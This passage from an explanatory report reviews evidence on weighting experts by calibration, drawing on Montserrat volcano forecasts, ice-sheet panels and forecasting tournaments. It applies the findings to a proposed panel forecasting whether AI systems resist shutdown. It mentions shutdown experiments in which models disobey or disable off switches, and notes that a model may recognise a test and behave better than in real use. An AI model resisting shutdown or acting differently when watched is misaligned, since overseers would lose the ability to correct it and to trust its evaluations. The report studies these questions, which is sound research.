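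The team scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. The team estimates that luck alone could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a study. Scrambling reproduced the very low scores even less often than the very high ones, so the evidence is stronger for consistently poor experts than for consistently excellent ones.

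Experts may differ consistently even though ten questions are too few to turn those differences into good weights. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that the differences would have to be luck if equal weights were at least as good as calibration weights, and their conclusion that the test also counts against equal weights does not follow. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Many real differences are much larger. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are therefore enough to identify someone whose ranges are very poor, but too few to rank two good experts reliably.

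Scrambling also can't show that skill carries over to the target questions. Someone who misunderstood percentiles or rushed through the calibration questions would do badly on all of them and look consistently unskilled. If that person took more care over the target questions, the low weight would be a mistake.

### Food-borne disease and the Great Barrier Reef

The World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease, whose experts formed 112 distinct panels, gave weaker support for calibration weights, even on the questions that set the weights. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) reports that calibration weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 62% of cases. Aspinall and colleagues give 69% for the same study. Both figures are far below the 97% that Colson and Cooke found when they scored their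 33 studies in the same way.

Many experts sat on several panels, so the 112 results are not independent. Aspinall and colleagues considered an out-of-sample test infeasible. As in the other studies, equal weights were slightly better calibrated, while calibration weights gave narrower distributions, with an average informativeness of 1.14 compared with about 0.5 for equal weights.

Aspinall and colleagues say the performance was weaker because the experts were scattered around the world, nobody interviewed them face to face, and the people conducting the elicitation were doing it for the first time. A first study of alignment researchers would probably have the same problems, so the WHO result may predict its performance better than the results from more experienced teams do.

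Hemming and colleagues compared the methods on forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef by 58 experts in eight groups. The median group's calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and with three of the four versions of calibration weighting, and 0.27 with the fourth. The versions with a cut-off again gave narrower distributions, which raised the median combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 or 0.60. But in some groups, these versions' best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. The team warns that calibration weights are not guaranteed to help. This comparison also used the same questions to set and test the weights.

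For another ecological study, on Asian carp in Lake Erie, Colson and Cooke found that calibration weights had about twice the combined score of equal weights on held-out questions.

### One very good expert

The advantage of calibration weights depends heavily on how well calibrated the panel's best expert is. In the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that calibration weights typically had 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was lower. The number of experts and questions made less difference. Organisers can't know beforehand whether they have recruited someone that well calibrated, and recruiting more people of average skill won't necessarily help.

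Which expert is best can also depend on the questions. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one training set, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% across training sets. Cooke and colleagues accept that their out-of-sample tests therefore support the method in general but can't validate the particular weights a study publishes.

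### Who ran the tests

Cooke invented the Classical Model and co-wrote the 2017 and 2020 analyses and both WHO papers. Mazzuchi worked on the test of every split and on the 2020 analysis. Clemen, and Lin and Cheng, who had less of a stake in the method, found the smallest advantage. But they also removed one question at a time, which is biased against calibration weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from who ran the test and how much from how they ran it.

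Colson and Cooke describe a 2011 comparison by Flandoli and colleagues as generally favouring calibration weights, but Williams and colleagues cite it as evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse. Both descriptions could be accurate if calibration weights had only a small advantage.

The developers have made their data public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The most useful addition would be an out-of-sample test by outsiders, using a score other than the one the method is built to maximise.

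### Tests on epidemics and language models

Researchers have also tested weighting by past performance with other formulas. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) combined computer models and human forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. For new cases, performance weights and equal weights gave similar results when the team used its main method of filling in missing forecasts. For deaths, performance weights improved the combination of computer models but made the combination of human forecasts worse. This pattern reversed when the team filled in missing forecasts differently, so the advantage of performance weights here is not reliable.

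In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used panels of language models. Each model gave a probability for every option on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They set the weights using a fifth of the questions in each subject and tested them on the rest. They used a logarithmic score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, instead of Cooke's formula, and gave each model separate weights for each subject.

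With three strong commercial models, equal weights gave the right answer 86.0% of the time and performance weights 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, the figures were 83.8% and 87.8%. The gap was largest when the panel included five simulated experts, some rigged to be confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weights then scored 67% and performance weights 89%. Without the simulated experts, the best single model did about as well as the performance-weighted panel.

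More calibration questions also helped. On the mixed panel, performance weights scored 85.9% with five questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty, but few busy researchers would agree to answer that many.

A panel of alignment researchers may be more like the mixed panel than the three strong models, because most human experts are badly calibrated. But Zheng and Zhang drew the calibration and target questions from the same test and the same subjects. A shutdown study could match its calibration and target questions almost as closely if the target were next year's rate of disobedience on a familiar test, but not if it were a question about AGI.

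## How expert panels performed on volcanoes and sea-level rise

Scientists advising on Montserrat's volcano could check most of their forecasts within a year, whereas those forecasting how much the polar ice sheets will have melted by 2100 have had almost nothing to check. In both cases, governments needed advice before the science was settled, and the organisers weighted experts' answers by calibration. A panel on AI shutdown would resemble both in some ways.

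### Forecasting eruptions on Montserrat

In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe ordered a major evacuation that lasted several months, but the eruption they feared never fully developed. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that volcanologists quarrelled in public and lost much of their credibility. Aspinall and Gordon Woo later suggested that scientists use Cooke's Classical Model in such a crisis.

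The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995, after 400 quiet years. The eruption destroyed the island's main town, and in June 1997 a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash, killed 19 people. The population fell from about 12,000 before the eruption to just over 4,000 by 2014.

*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the system that followed. A risk panel began work in December 1997, and in 2003 a scientific committee appointed by the British government replaced it. The committee usually met every six months, while the island's observatory gave the day-to-day advice. Members looked at monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. They then estimated the probabilities of typically 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion or a collapse of the lava dome, and gave a range for each probability. The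 estimates usually covered the year ahead. An assessment was valid only until the next significant event, because that would change the conditions the experts had in mind.

The organisers turned these probabilities into a risk of death for each zone of the island. For example, suppose the pooled chance of a large dome collapse in the next year is 5%, and the chance that the resulting flow reaches a particular zone is 10%. Hardly anyone caught in such a flow survives, so a person who is always in that zone has about a 1 in 200 chance of dying this way. The real calculation covered several hazards, and the organisers ran many simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges, so the final risk was also a range.

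Residents could read the result as, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed in the next year. For officials, the committee combined the simulations with census figures to estimate the chance of any given number of deaths. In May 2003, these estimates showed how much a larger evacuation zone would reduce the risk of many people dying at once.

The calibration questions were prepared less carefully than the rest. Aspinall says the organisers drew up a small set in a hurry in the first weeks of the crisis. One was about the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory over the following decade, and nearly all answered these questions.

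With the standard formula, the highest weight in this group was 48,000 times the lowest. Reducing the calibration power setting to a third cut the ratio to 27. Aspinall reports that organisers of volcano studies have limited the weights in similar ways so that the people commissioning the work would accept the mix of experts. The Montserrat record therefore does not strictly test the Classical Model as Cooke designed it.

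### What the Montserrat check measured

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's scenario probabilities with what happened. They classed 75 of the scenarios as life-critical, and for 83% of those, or about 62, the committee's forecast beat an uninformed baseline. They used the Brier skill score, which weather forecasters also use:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

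A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does as well as the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below 0. If the baseline is 50% and the committee gives a 10% chance to an explosion that doesn't happen, the baseline's squared error is 0.25, the committee's is 0.01, and the committee's skill score is 0.96. If the explosion does happen, the committee's squared error is 0.81 and its skill score is −2.24.

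A loss can therefore be much larger than a win, which makes the share of wins a weak measure. If 17 of 100 scenarios happen, a forecaster who answers 10% every time beats the 50% baseline 83 times without being able to tell one scenario from another. The same answers would also win 83 times against a baseline of 17%, the true frequency, although their average Brier score would be slightly worse than the baseline's (0.146 against 0.141).

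The committee probably did better than that, since its members had monitoring data and were judging specific events. But Aspinall and Wadge don't say what the baseline was, how often the events happened, or what the average skill score was. The 75 forecasts also overlap, because year-ahead forecasts were made every six months and several scenarios depend on whether the dome is growing.

The check has no comparison with equal weights either, so it can't show that the weights helped, though it is evidence that a standing panel with a fixed procedure can make useful forecasts. If the organisers still have each member's answers, they could calculate the equally weighted forecasts and score them on the same 110 scenarios. Those answers would also be better for calibration than questions about past evacuations, because they are the kind of forecast the committee was there to make.

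Other parts of the record are encouraging. No hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the scale their scenarios allowed for, so they seem to have listed the right dangers. The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the time Aspinall and Wadge were writing. Several later flows came closer to populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. Aspinall and Wadge admit, though, that few if any decisions about zone boundaries can be traced to a specific piece of the committee's advice.

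### Two panels on the ice sheets

An ice sheet can lose ice slowly for decades and then much faster if part of it becomes unstable. Satellites have measured whole ice sheets only since 1992, and computer models still represent this instability poorly. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, therefore asked specialists how fast ice loss from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would be raising sea level in 2100. They invited 26 specialists in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of those answered again in 2012.

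The panel's pooled median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The results of the two rounds were almost the same, so the panel's views were stable, though they could still be wrong.

The weights came from only four calibration questions, and Bamber and Aspinall say they would have liked more. Four questions can hardly separate good experts from poor ones. Suppose one true value falls below an expert's 90% range, one falls above it, and the other two fall inside, one on each side of the expert's median. That expert's ranges have missed half the true values, but the calibration score is still 0.25, far above the usual failing mark of 0.05.

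Even so, the weights made a large difference to one answer, the probability that the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend and not a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the mean was about 60% in both rounds. With calibration weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. A government reading the 2010 results would have learned that a trend was slightly more likely than not if the weights were equal, but fairly unlikely if they were based on calibration.

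The second study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), was much more thorough. It brought together 22 experts in 2018 for two-day workshops, 13 in Washington and nine near London. The experts answered 16 calibration questions; one such question in the earlier work was the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. They discussed the target questions as a group but answered in private. On the second day they saw provisional results, combined with equal weights and with weights based on the calibration questions, and could revise their answers, though few did.

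The organisers fixed the temperature in advance, with one path reaching 2 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2100 and another reaching 5 °C. This kept disagreement about future warming out of the answers, just as the condition about AGI removed a source of disagreement from the shutdown question.

After adding the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water, Bamber and colleagues put the median rise by 2100 at 69 cm on the cooler path and 111 cm on the warmer one. On the warmer path, the 90% range ran from 62 to 238 cm and the 83rd percentile was 174 cm. These figures put the chance of exceeding 2 metres between 5% and 17%, which is unlikely but still a large risk for a city designing a flood barrier to last a century.

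Even in this careful study, experts misread questions. The team dropped two experts' answers because one had defined the physical processes differently and the other had misunderstood the starting values. Four of the 22 had also counted all the ice flowing into the sea, although ice that was already below the level at which it would float adds nothing to sea level. One of these four had a large weight, so the team corrected that person's figures with a computer model. Alignment researchers don't have a model that could convert one person's meaning of "resists shutdown" into another's.

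### How the weights changed the forecast

Eight of the 20 remaining experts had calibration scores above 0.01. The cut-off with the best combined score would have kept only two of them, and the team chose 0.01 instead so that both workshops were represented. This table shows what the ice sheets alone add by 2100 on the 5 °C path, in centimetres, according to Bamber and colleagues:

| Method | Experts with any weight | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
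|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 20 | 86 | 12 | 81 | 177 |
| Calibration weights, best-scoring cut-off | 2 | 56 | 1 | 51 | 130 |
| Equal weights, cut-off at 0.01 | 8 | 63 | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Calibration weights, cut-off at 0.01 | 8 | 59 | −1 | 43 | 170 |

(The published figures add about 8 cm for ice loss continuing at the rate of 2000–2010.)

The first two rows treat the processes that add or remove ice as unrelated, while the last two use the experts' answers about how they are related. This difference affects the percentiles but not the means, so the means are the safest to compare. Leaving out the 12 experts with the lowest calibration scores reduced the mean from 86 to 63 cm. Weighting the other eight by their scores further reduced it only to 59 cm, so most of the change came from the exclusion. The excluded experts must have averaged about 100 cm.

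The exclusion removed a bias towards high estimates if calibration on the 16 questions carries over to the year 2100, but otherwise the organisers lowered the forecast by leaving out most of the experts who were more worried. We can't tell which is true from the calibration questions. Weighting all 20 experts equally also did acceptably on them, with a calibration score of 0.13. The published weights scored 0.63, but on the same questions used to set them.

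The two-expert version's advantage in precision was also smaller for the ice sheets' total in 2100. Equal weights gave ranges roughly twice as wide on average, but the equally weighted range for that total is only about 28% wider in the table.

Even the best-calibrated experts were far apart on the target question. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the same answers and listed weights of 0.30 and 0.28 for the top two experts. One expected the ice sheets to contribute an average of 43 cm, and the other expected 79 cm.

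The reanalysis also shows that the estimated chance of extreme sea-level rise depends heavily on whether bad outcomes occur together. The experts had estimated, for example, how likely surface melting in Greenland was to exceed their 95th percentile if the flow of its ice into the sea exceeded theirs for that. If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%, but many experts gave higher figures for pairs like this. Taking these answers into account raised the probability that the ice sheets alone add more than 2 metres by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%, while the mean hardly changed.

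A shutdown study that covers several safeguards would also need to ask how likely one safeguard is to fail when another does. If two safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing and fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the second has a 50% chance of failing whenever the first does, both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. An organiser who asks about each safeguard separately can't tell these cases apart.

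### The dispute over consensus

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the first ice-sheet study concealed how much its experts disagreed. Some experts gave far higher upper limits than others, especially for Antarctica, and a weighted average doesn't show this. The weighted upper limits for both parts of Antarctica were close to the highest individual answers because a few experts with very high estimates also had high weights. In the 2018 panel, by contrast, weighting lowered the forecast.

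They proposed treating all the experts equally and keeping their disagreement in the result. Their method draws a plausible set of percentiles from the spread of the experts' answers, calculates the total rise, and repeats this thousands of times. Each repetition gives a different 95th percentile. The median of these was 53 cm, compared with the original 84 cm, and the middle half of them ranged from 38 to 77 cm.

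De Vries and van de Wal's second objection was that the upper limit of 84 cm depended on choices the experts had not made. The experts gave yearly rates for each ice sheet in 2100, but Bamber and Aspinall wanted the total rise by then, so they had to assume how the rates would grow, how the three ice sheets were related, and what shape each distribution had. They chose a log-normal curve, which needs a lowest possible value, and nobody had asked the experts for one. When de Vries and van de Wal calculated that value from the three elicited percentiles, the 95th percentile for the total rise went up to 117 cm. When they set it at −3 mm a year for each ice sheet, the 95th percentile was 70 cm, so the same expert answers had now produced upper limits of 53, 70, 84 and 117 cm.

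In *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) correctly replied that their critics had misdescribed the weights, which came from the calibration questions and not from the experts' ratings of their own expertise. They added that "level of consensus" had no definition, and that they had not found two camps whose ranges didn't overlap but would have gone back to the experts if they had. They also said that their software didn't require them to choose a lowest value for the curve, but accepted that other shapes were possible.

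They mainly argued that the critics' method is just an unusual way of averaging quantiles, which has a poor record on calibration questions. The two methods are slightly different, because averaging the experts' answers gives one number, whereas de Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve to the whole spread of answers and sampled from it.

But the worry behind the argument is sound, because 53 cm and 84 cm measure different things. The 53 cm is roughly where a typical expert would put the 95th percentile, while the 84 cm is meant to be the rise that the sea has a 5% chance of exceeding once the experts' distributions are combined. Suppose one expert's 95th percentile is 30 cm and another's is 90 cm. The midpoint is 60 cm, but the second expert may see a 20% chance of a rise above that. Even if the first expert sees no chance of it, averaging the two probabilities gives 10%, twice what a reader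 would expect for a 95th percentile.

Someone building a sea wall needs the combined distribution, while the range from 38 to 77 cm shows how far the experts agree. The original study could have published both. Alignment researchers disagree at least as widely. Organisers who combine their views should also report how the upper limit changes under other reasonable assumptions, because those assumptions mattered as much as the weights in the sea-level study.

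### What happened to the high estimates

Later research has neither confirmed nor refuted the upper end of these forecasts. The experts became less certain between the two studies. In 2012 they expected about 3.5 °C of warming and gave a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm for the ice sheets. Six years later the range was −5 to 73 cm for 2 °C and −1 to 170 cm for 5 °C, before the team added the continuing losses. Bamber and colleagues attributed the added uncertainty partly to new research on processes that could speed up the loss, including the collapse of tall ice cliffs. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* calls the same effect "negative learning", in which better understanding makes forecasts diverge.

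If the experts all raised their upper limits because of the same new theory, a later result against that theory could lead them all to lower those limits.

Observations have not narrowed the projected range of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by much. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* combined expert judgements with a model and found a 90% range of 14 to 55 cm by 2100. Adding measurements and evidence from past climates changed it only to 15 to 55 cm. The result, especially at the extremes, depended considerably on how the analysts turned the experts' answers into probability distributions.

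Official assessments have treated the high estimates cautiously. The 2019 paper's upper figure of more than 2 metres was over twice the highest value in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2021 the IPCC kept the top of its main range for very high emissions close to a metre, but said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. That is a reasonable way for a planner to use a panel whose upper limit nobody can test. The experts' answers can also guide research. Bamber et al. (2022) traced the experts' uncertainty about this century mainly to surface melting in Greenland and unstable ice flow in West Antarctica.

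The earliest date in the 2018 questions was 2050. If the organisers had also asked about ice loss in 2020 and 2025, they could by now have compared the panel's forecasts with satellite measurements, and tested whether the eight experts they kept were forecasting more accurately than the 12 they left out.

### What an alignment panel would have

A study of shutdown could get feedback as quickly as the Montserrat committee did, but only on questions about test results for new models, which arrive within months. A committee that answered 15 such questions twice a year would have 110 scored forecasts in under four years. Its answers to the conditional question about AGI would be more like the ice-sheet experts' forecasts, because they could not be scored for years and perhaps never could be.

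A panel of alignment researchers would also have less common ground than the ice-sheet experts, who disagree about quantities but agree on how they fit together. An ice sheet adds to sea level what it loses through melting and flow into the sea, minus what it gains from snow, so organisers can ask about each part and combine the answers. To estimate the chance that an AI system would resist shutdown, they could ask how likely it is to be able to resist and how likely it would then be to try, and multiply the two probabilities. But researchers who disagree about what kind of agent training produces may also disagree about what "try" means, and no physical measurement can settle that.

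Outcomes are also harder to recognise in alignment, where shutdown tests don't yet share a definition of failure. On Montserrat, everyone could see whether a flow had reached a valley, and glaciologists agree on what a centimetre of sea-level rise means.

Volcanoes and ice sheets don't react to being studied, but AI models and their developers can. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A developer who hears that a panel expects a failure may fix the problem before it occurs, which would make a useful forecast look wrong. On Montserrat, a warning could change how many people died but not whether the dome collapsed, so the committee could score its forecasts of the hazard separately from the death toll. A shutdown panel can make a similar separation by asking about a fixed model under a fixed set of safeguards.

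An AI panel could also easily copy the committee's rule that an assessment lasts only until the next significant event. That event might be a new training method, or a model that does much better than its predecessors on long tasks. These now appear often enough that a panel that met every six months would sometimes have to meet early.

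## Finding calibration questions for alignment researchers

Organisers can calculate calibration weights for alignment researchers only from questions that resolve, and the questions researchers argue about most may never resolve. Organisers therefore need other questions, close enough to the dispute for a good score to be informative about it. Cooke, writing in Resources, says a study usually uses about ten calibration questions. Forecasting tournaments can select from far more people. Philip Tetlock's winning team drew on more than 3,000 people and kept the best 2%, which is at least 60. Selecting the best 2% of a hundred alignment researchers would leave two people.

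### What could serve as a calibration question

A laboratory with a finished but unpublished experiment can supply a question whose answer the organisers know at once. Mathematicians have used this idea to test AI systems on problems the systems could not have seen. Nature reports that the First Proof project asked ten researchers for one question each that they had solved but not published. An alignment version might ask fifteen teams for one result each, such as how much a new model's rate of disobedience rises without a signature check. Contributors would answer the fourteen questions from the other teams.

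Panellists should also say which results they have already heard about, because news spreads quickly in a small field. Teams may prefer to contribute results that make their work look good. Organisers can prevent such selection by agreeing on the experiment before the team runs it and using the result whatever it is.

Replications are another source of calibration questions. Before Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's shutdown test with clearer instructions, organisers could have asked how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would comply immediately. The answer was 100%, and a researcher who attributed the original result to a survival instinct might have guessed much lower. It is better to ask how large an effect will be than whether it will replicate, because a yes-or-no answer is little evidence of anyone's skill. However, the published result anchors everyone to the same number, and an exact repeat may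 be impossible because developers retire old models.

Safety-test scores of models not yet released are the closest match to the test question about *ShutdownMod*, and they arrive within months. But many of these scores are near zero, which can make Cooke's method penalise an expert whose beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will never disobey. The expert's 5th percentile then has to be 0%, and Cooke's method counts a true value of 0% as falling in the lowest bin. For a calibrated expert, this will happen on 30% of such questions instead of 5%. To avoid this, organisers should choose tests on which every current model fails fairly often.

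Forecasts of AI capabilities are plentiful and mostly easy to check, but they are less closely related to the dispute about shutdown. They can also be noisier than they look. When GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, one extra solution moves the score by almost seven percentage points. The four best models before it had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

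Companies' own risk ratings sound more relevant, but a company can change or drop them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating from low to medium for "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to avoid being shut down. The median forecaster gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. A similar question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

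Panellists can now use AI to answer whichever questions the organisers choose. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals still beat the ten best bots, but by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. If only some panellists use a chatbot, the calibration scores will partly measure who used one. To address this, organisers can watch panellists answer, or give everyone the same AI forecast at the start and see who improves on it.

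### How AI forecasters have done

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which months of argument in 2022 changed few minds, has since produced a useful record of accuracy. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

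| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Experts also gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in each field were more optimistic about their own technology than the superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

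The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Combining the forecasts was far more useful than knowing which group to ask, since the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

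The correlations between participants' short-run scores and their estimates of various dangers by 2100 were all close to zero. Among the members of the public who take part in LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that people who had forecast well in other studies expected neither more nor less AI progress than people who had forecast badly. These results are no reason to trust worried forecasters over unworried ones, or the reverse, but they don't prove that skill and opinion are unrelated. A few dozen questions measure a person's skill poorly, and noise in that measure pulls any correlation towards zero.

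The ranking of the groups has not been stable either. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in contests that machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, and experts underestimated it even more. This is the reverse of the ranking in the tournament.

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed did better, at least at forecasting test scores. Most had worked or studied in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. At the end of 2024 or soon after, they forecast the best AI scores of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They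 also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later.

LEAP's longer forecasts soon looked too cautious. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000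 OpenAI agents solved one of these problems in 88 hours.

However, the forecasts that people can score early are a biased sample. A question about what AI will have achieved by the end of 2026 can be settled in May if progress is fast, but stays open until January if progress is slow. Anyone who counts the errors in October will therefore find mostly underestimates of progress. Todd's tally includes a forecast that held up, the common expectation that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

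Some people have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the very rapid pace described in their own scenario. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

### One surprise, many questions

Errors in AI forecasts tend to go in the same direction because the forecasts all depend on the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the maths and computer-use tests in its survey are closely correlated with scores on the coding and research tests, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying ability. When that ability grows faster than expected, an expert's forecasts can be too low on every question.

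Calleo derives a limit on what such a set of questions is worth. Let ρ be the smallest correlation between any two questions. It measures whether an expert who is surprised by a high result on one question tends to be surprised by a high result on the other. The effective number of questions is then always less than:

3.684 / ρ

The 3.684 comes from the four bins that the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles create. If ρ is 0.25, the limit is 3.684 / 0.25 = 14.7, which is the earlier figure of about 15 independent questions. Most of the benefit comes from the early questions. Ten are worth at most 6.2 independent ones, 20 at most 8.7, and 100 at most 13. If ρ is 0.5, the limit falls to about seven. The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, but questions that are all about next year's benchmark scores could easily be that closely related.

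The shared surprise also affects who looks skilled. In a year of unexpectedly fast progress, people who always expect fast progress will score well on most of the questions, and a slow year will favour the others. If those who expect fast progress also tend to distrust shutdown, the panel's answer about shutdown could depend on the year the organisers ran the study.

Organisers can reduce how much the answers depend on the general pace of progress by asking about differences within one model. For example, a more capable model may disobey less often both with and without a signature check. Predicting the gap between the two rates depends less on predicting the pace of progress and more on understanding why models disobey. Spreading the questions over several years also helps, because unexpectedly fast or slow progress in one year can affect all the questions about that year.

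If the whole panel errs in the same direction, changing its members' weights can't fix the error, but adjusting their forecasts might. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives its experts' median forecasts with and without an adjustment for pessimism. Such an adjustment works only if the bias persists. It would also be hard to apply here, because an organiser who knows that someone tends to underestimate benchmark scores still can't tell whether to raise or lower that person's credence in reliable shutdown.

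### Does skill at forecasting tests transfer?

The transfer problem is that skill at forecasting test scores may not carry over to unsettled technical questions. A person can forecast scores well by extending trends, knowing when laboratories release models and giving sensibly wide ranges. Those skills don't settle whether Thornley's theorem describes the systems people will build, which depends on what kind of agent training produces. A philosopher who has thought about this for ten years may forecast scores badly because they have never looked at a leaderboard.

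Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over, even between related subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews the predictions for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions, such as the rise of AI agents, mostly came true, but the political and cultural ones, such as a big surge in AI propaganda, mostly didn't. Nardo also credits some forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning, which is much closer to what a shutdown study needs, but doesn't give a scored list of those predictions. A good overall record can also hide bias in some highly consequential areas, as it did for crowds in an analysis of about a million resolved questions described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

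Some skill on calibration questions probably transfers to the target question. Someone who has learned that their 90% ranges are too narrow may also be more careful about a credence of 0.95 in a theory. But the correlation has to be fairly strong to justify giving a few people all the weight. If skill follows a bell curve, the two best scorers on a panel of 30 will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the panel's average on the calibration questions. If that score has a correlation of 0.5 with skill on the target question, they would be about 0.9 standard deviations better than average there, but only 0.18 better if the correlation is 0.1. In the tournament, the median of the whole group beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation, and organisers who rely on two people give up part of that gain.

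To show transfer, a study would have to set experts' weights using one kind of question and find that those weights improve forecasts on a different kind. For example, it could set the weights using forecasts of 2027 benchmark scores and test them on forecasts of 2028 safety experiments. LEAP can try something similar, since it will keep surveying its panel through 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also wants to see what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, but even if good forecasters agreed about shutdown, that would not show they were right.

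Calibration questions can also differ from the target questions in how far ahead they look. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, which will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

A more direct test would check panellists' theories of shutdown against experiments. The organisers could describe a new way of training a small model, ask each panellist how often the resulting model will disable its off switch, and then train it. Over twenty such experiments, a researcher with a sound account of what training produces should predict better than one without. If the same people also did best on ordinary test forecasts, that would be a good reason to use those forecasts as calibration questions.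 The organisers would still be assuming that what holds for small models also holds for far more capable ones.

Testing AI forecasters could be an inexpensive trial run before testing people. Alexander argues that researchers need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less familiar types of question, such as conditional ones. A bot can answer thousands of questions of each type, so the decline should be easy to measure, although people may not follow the same pattern.

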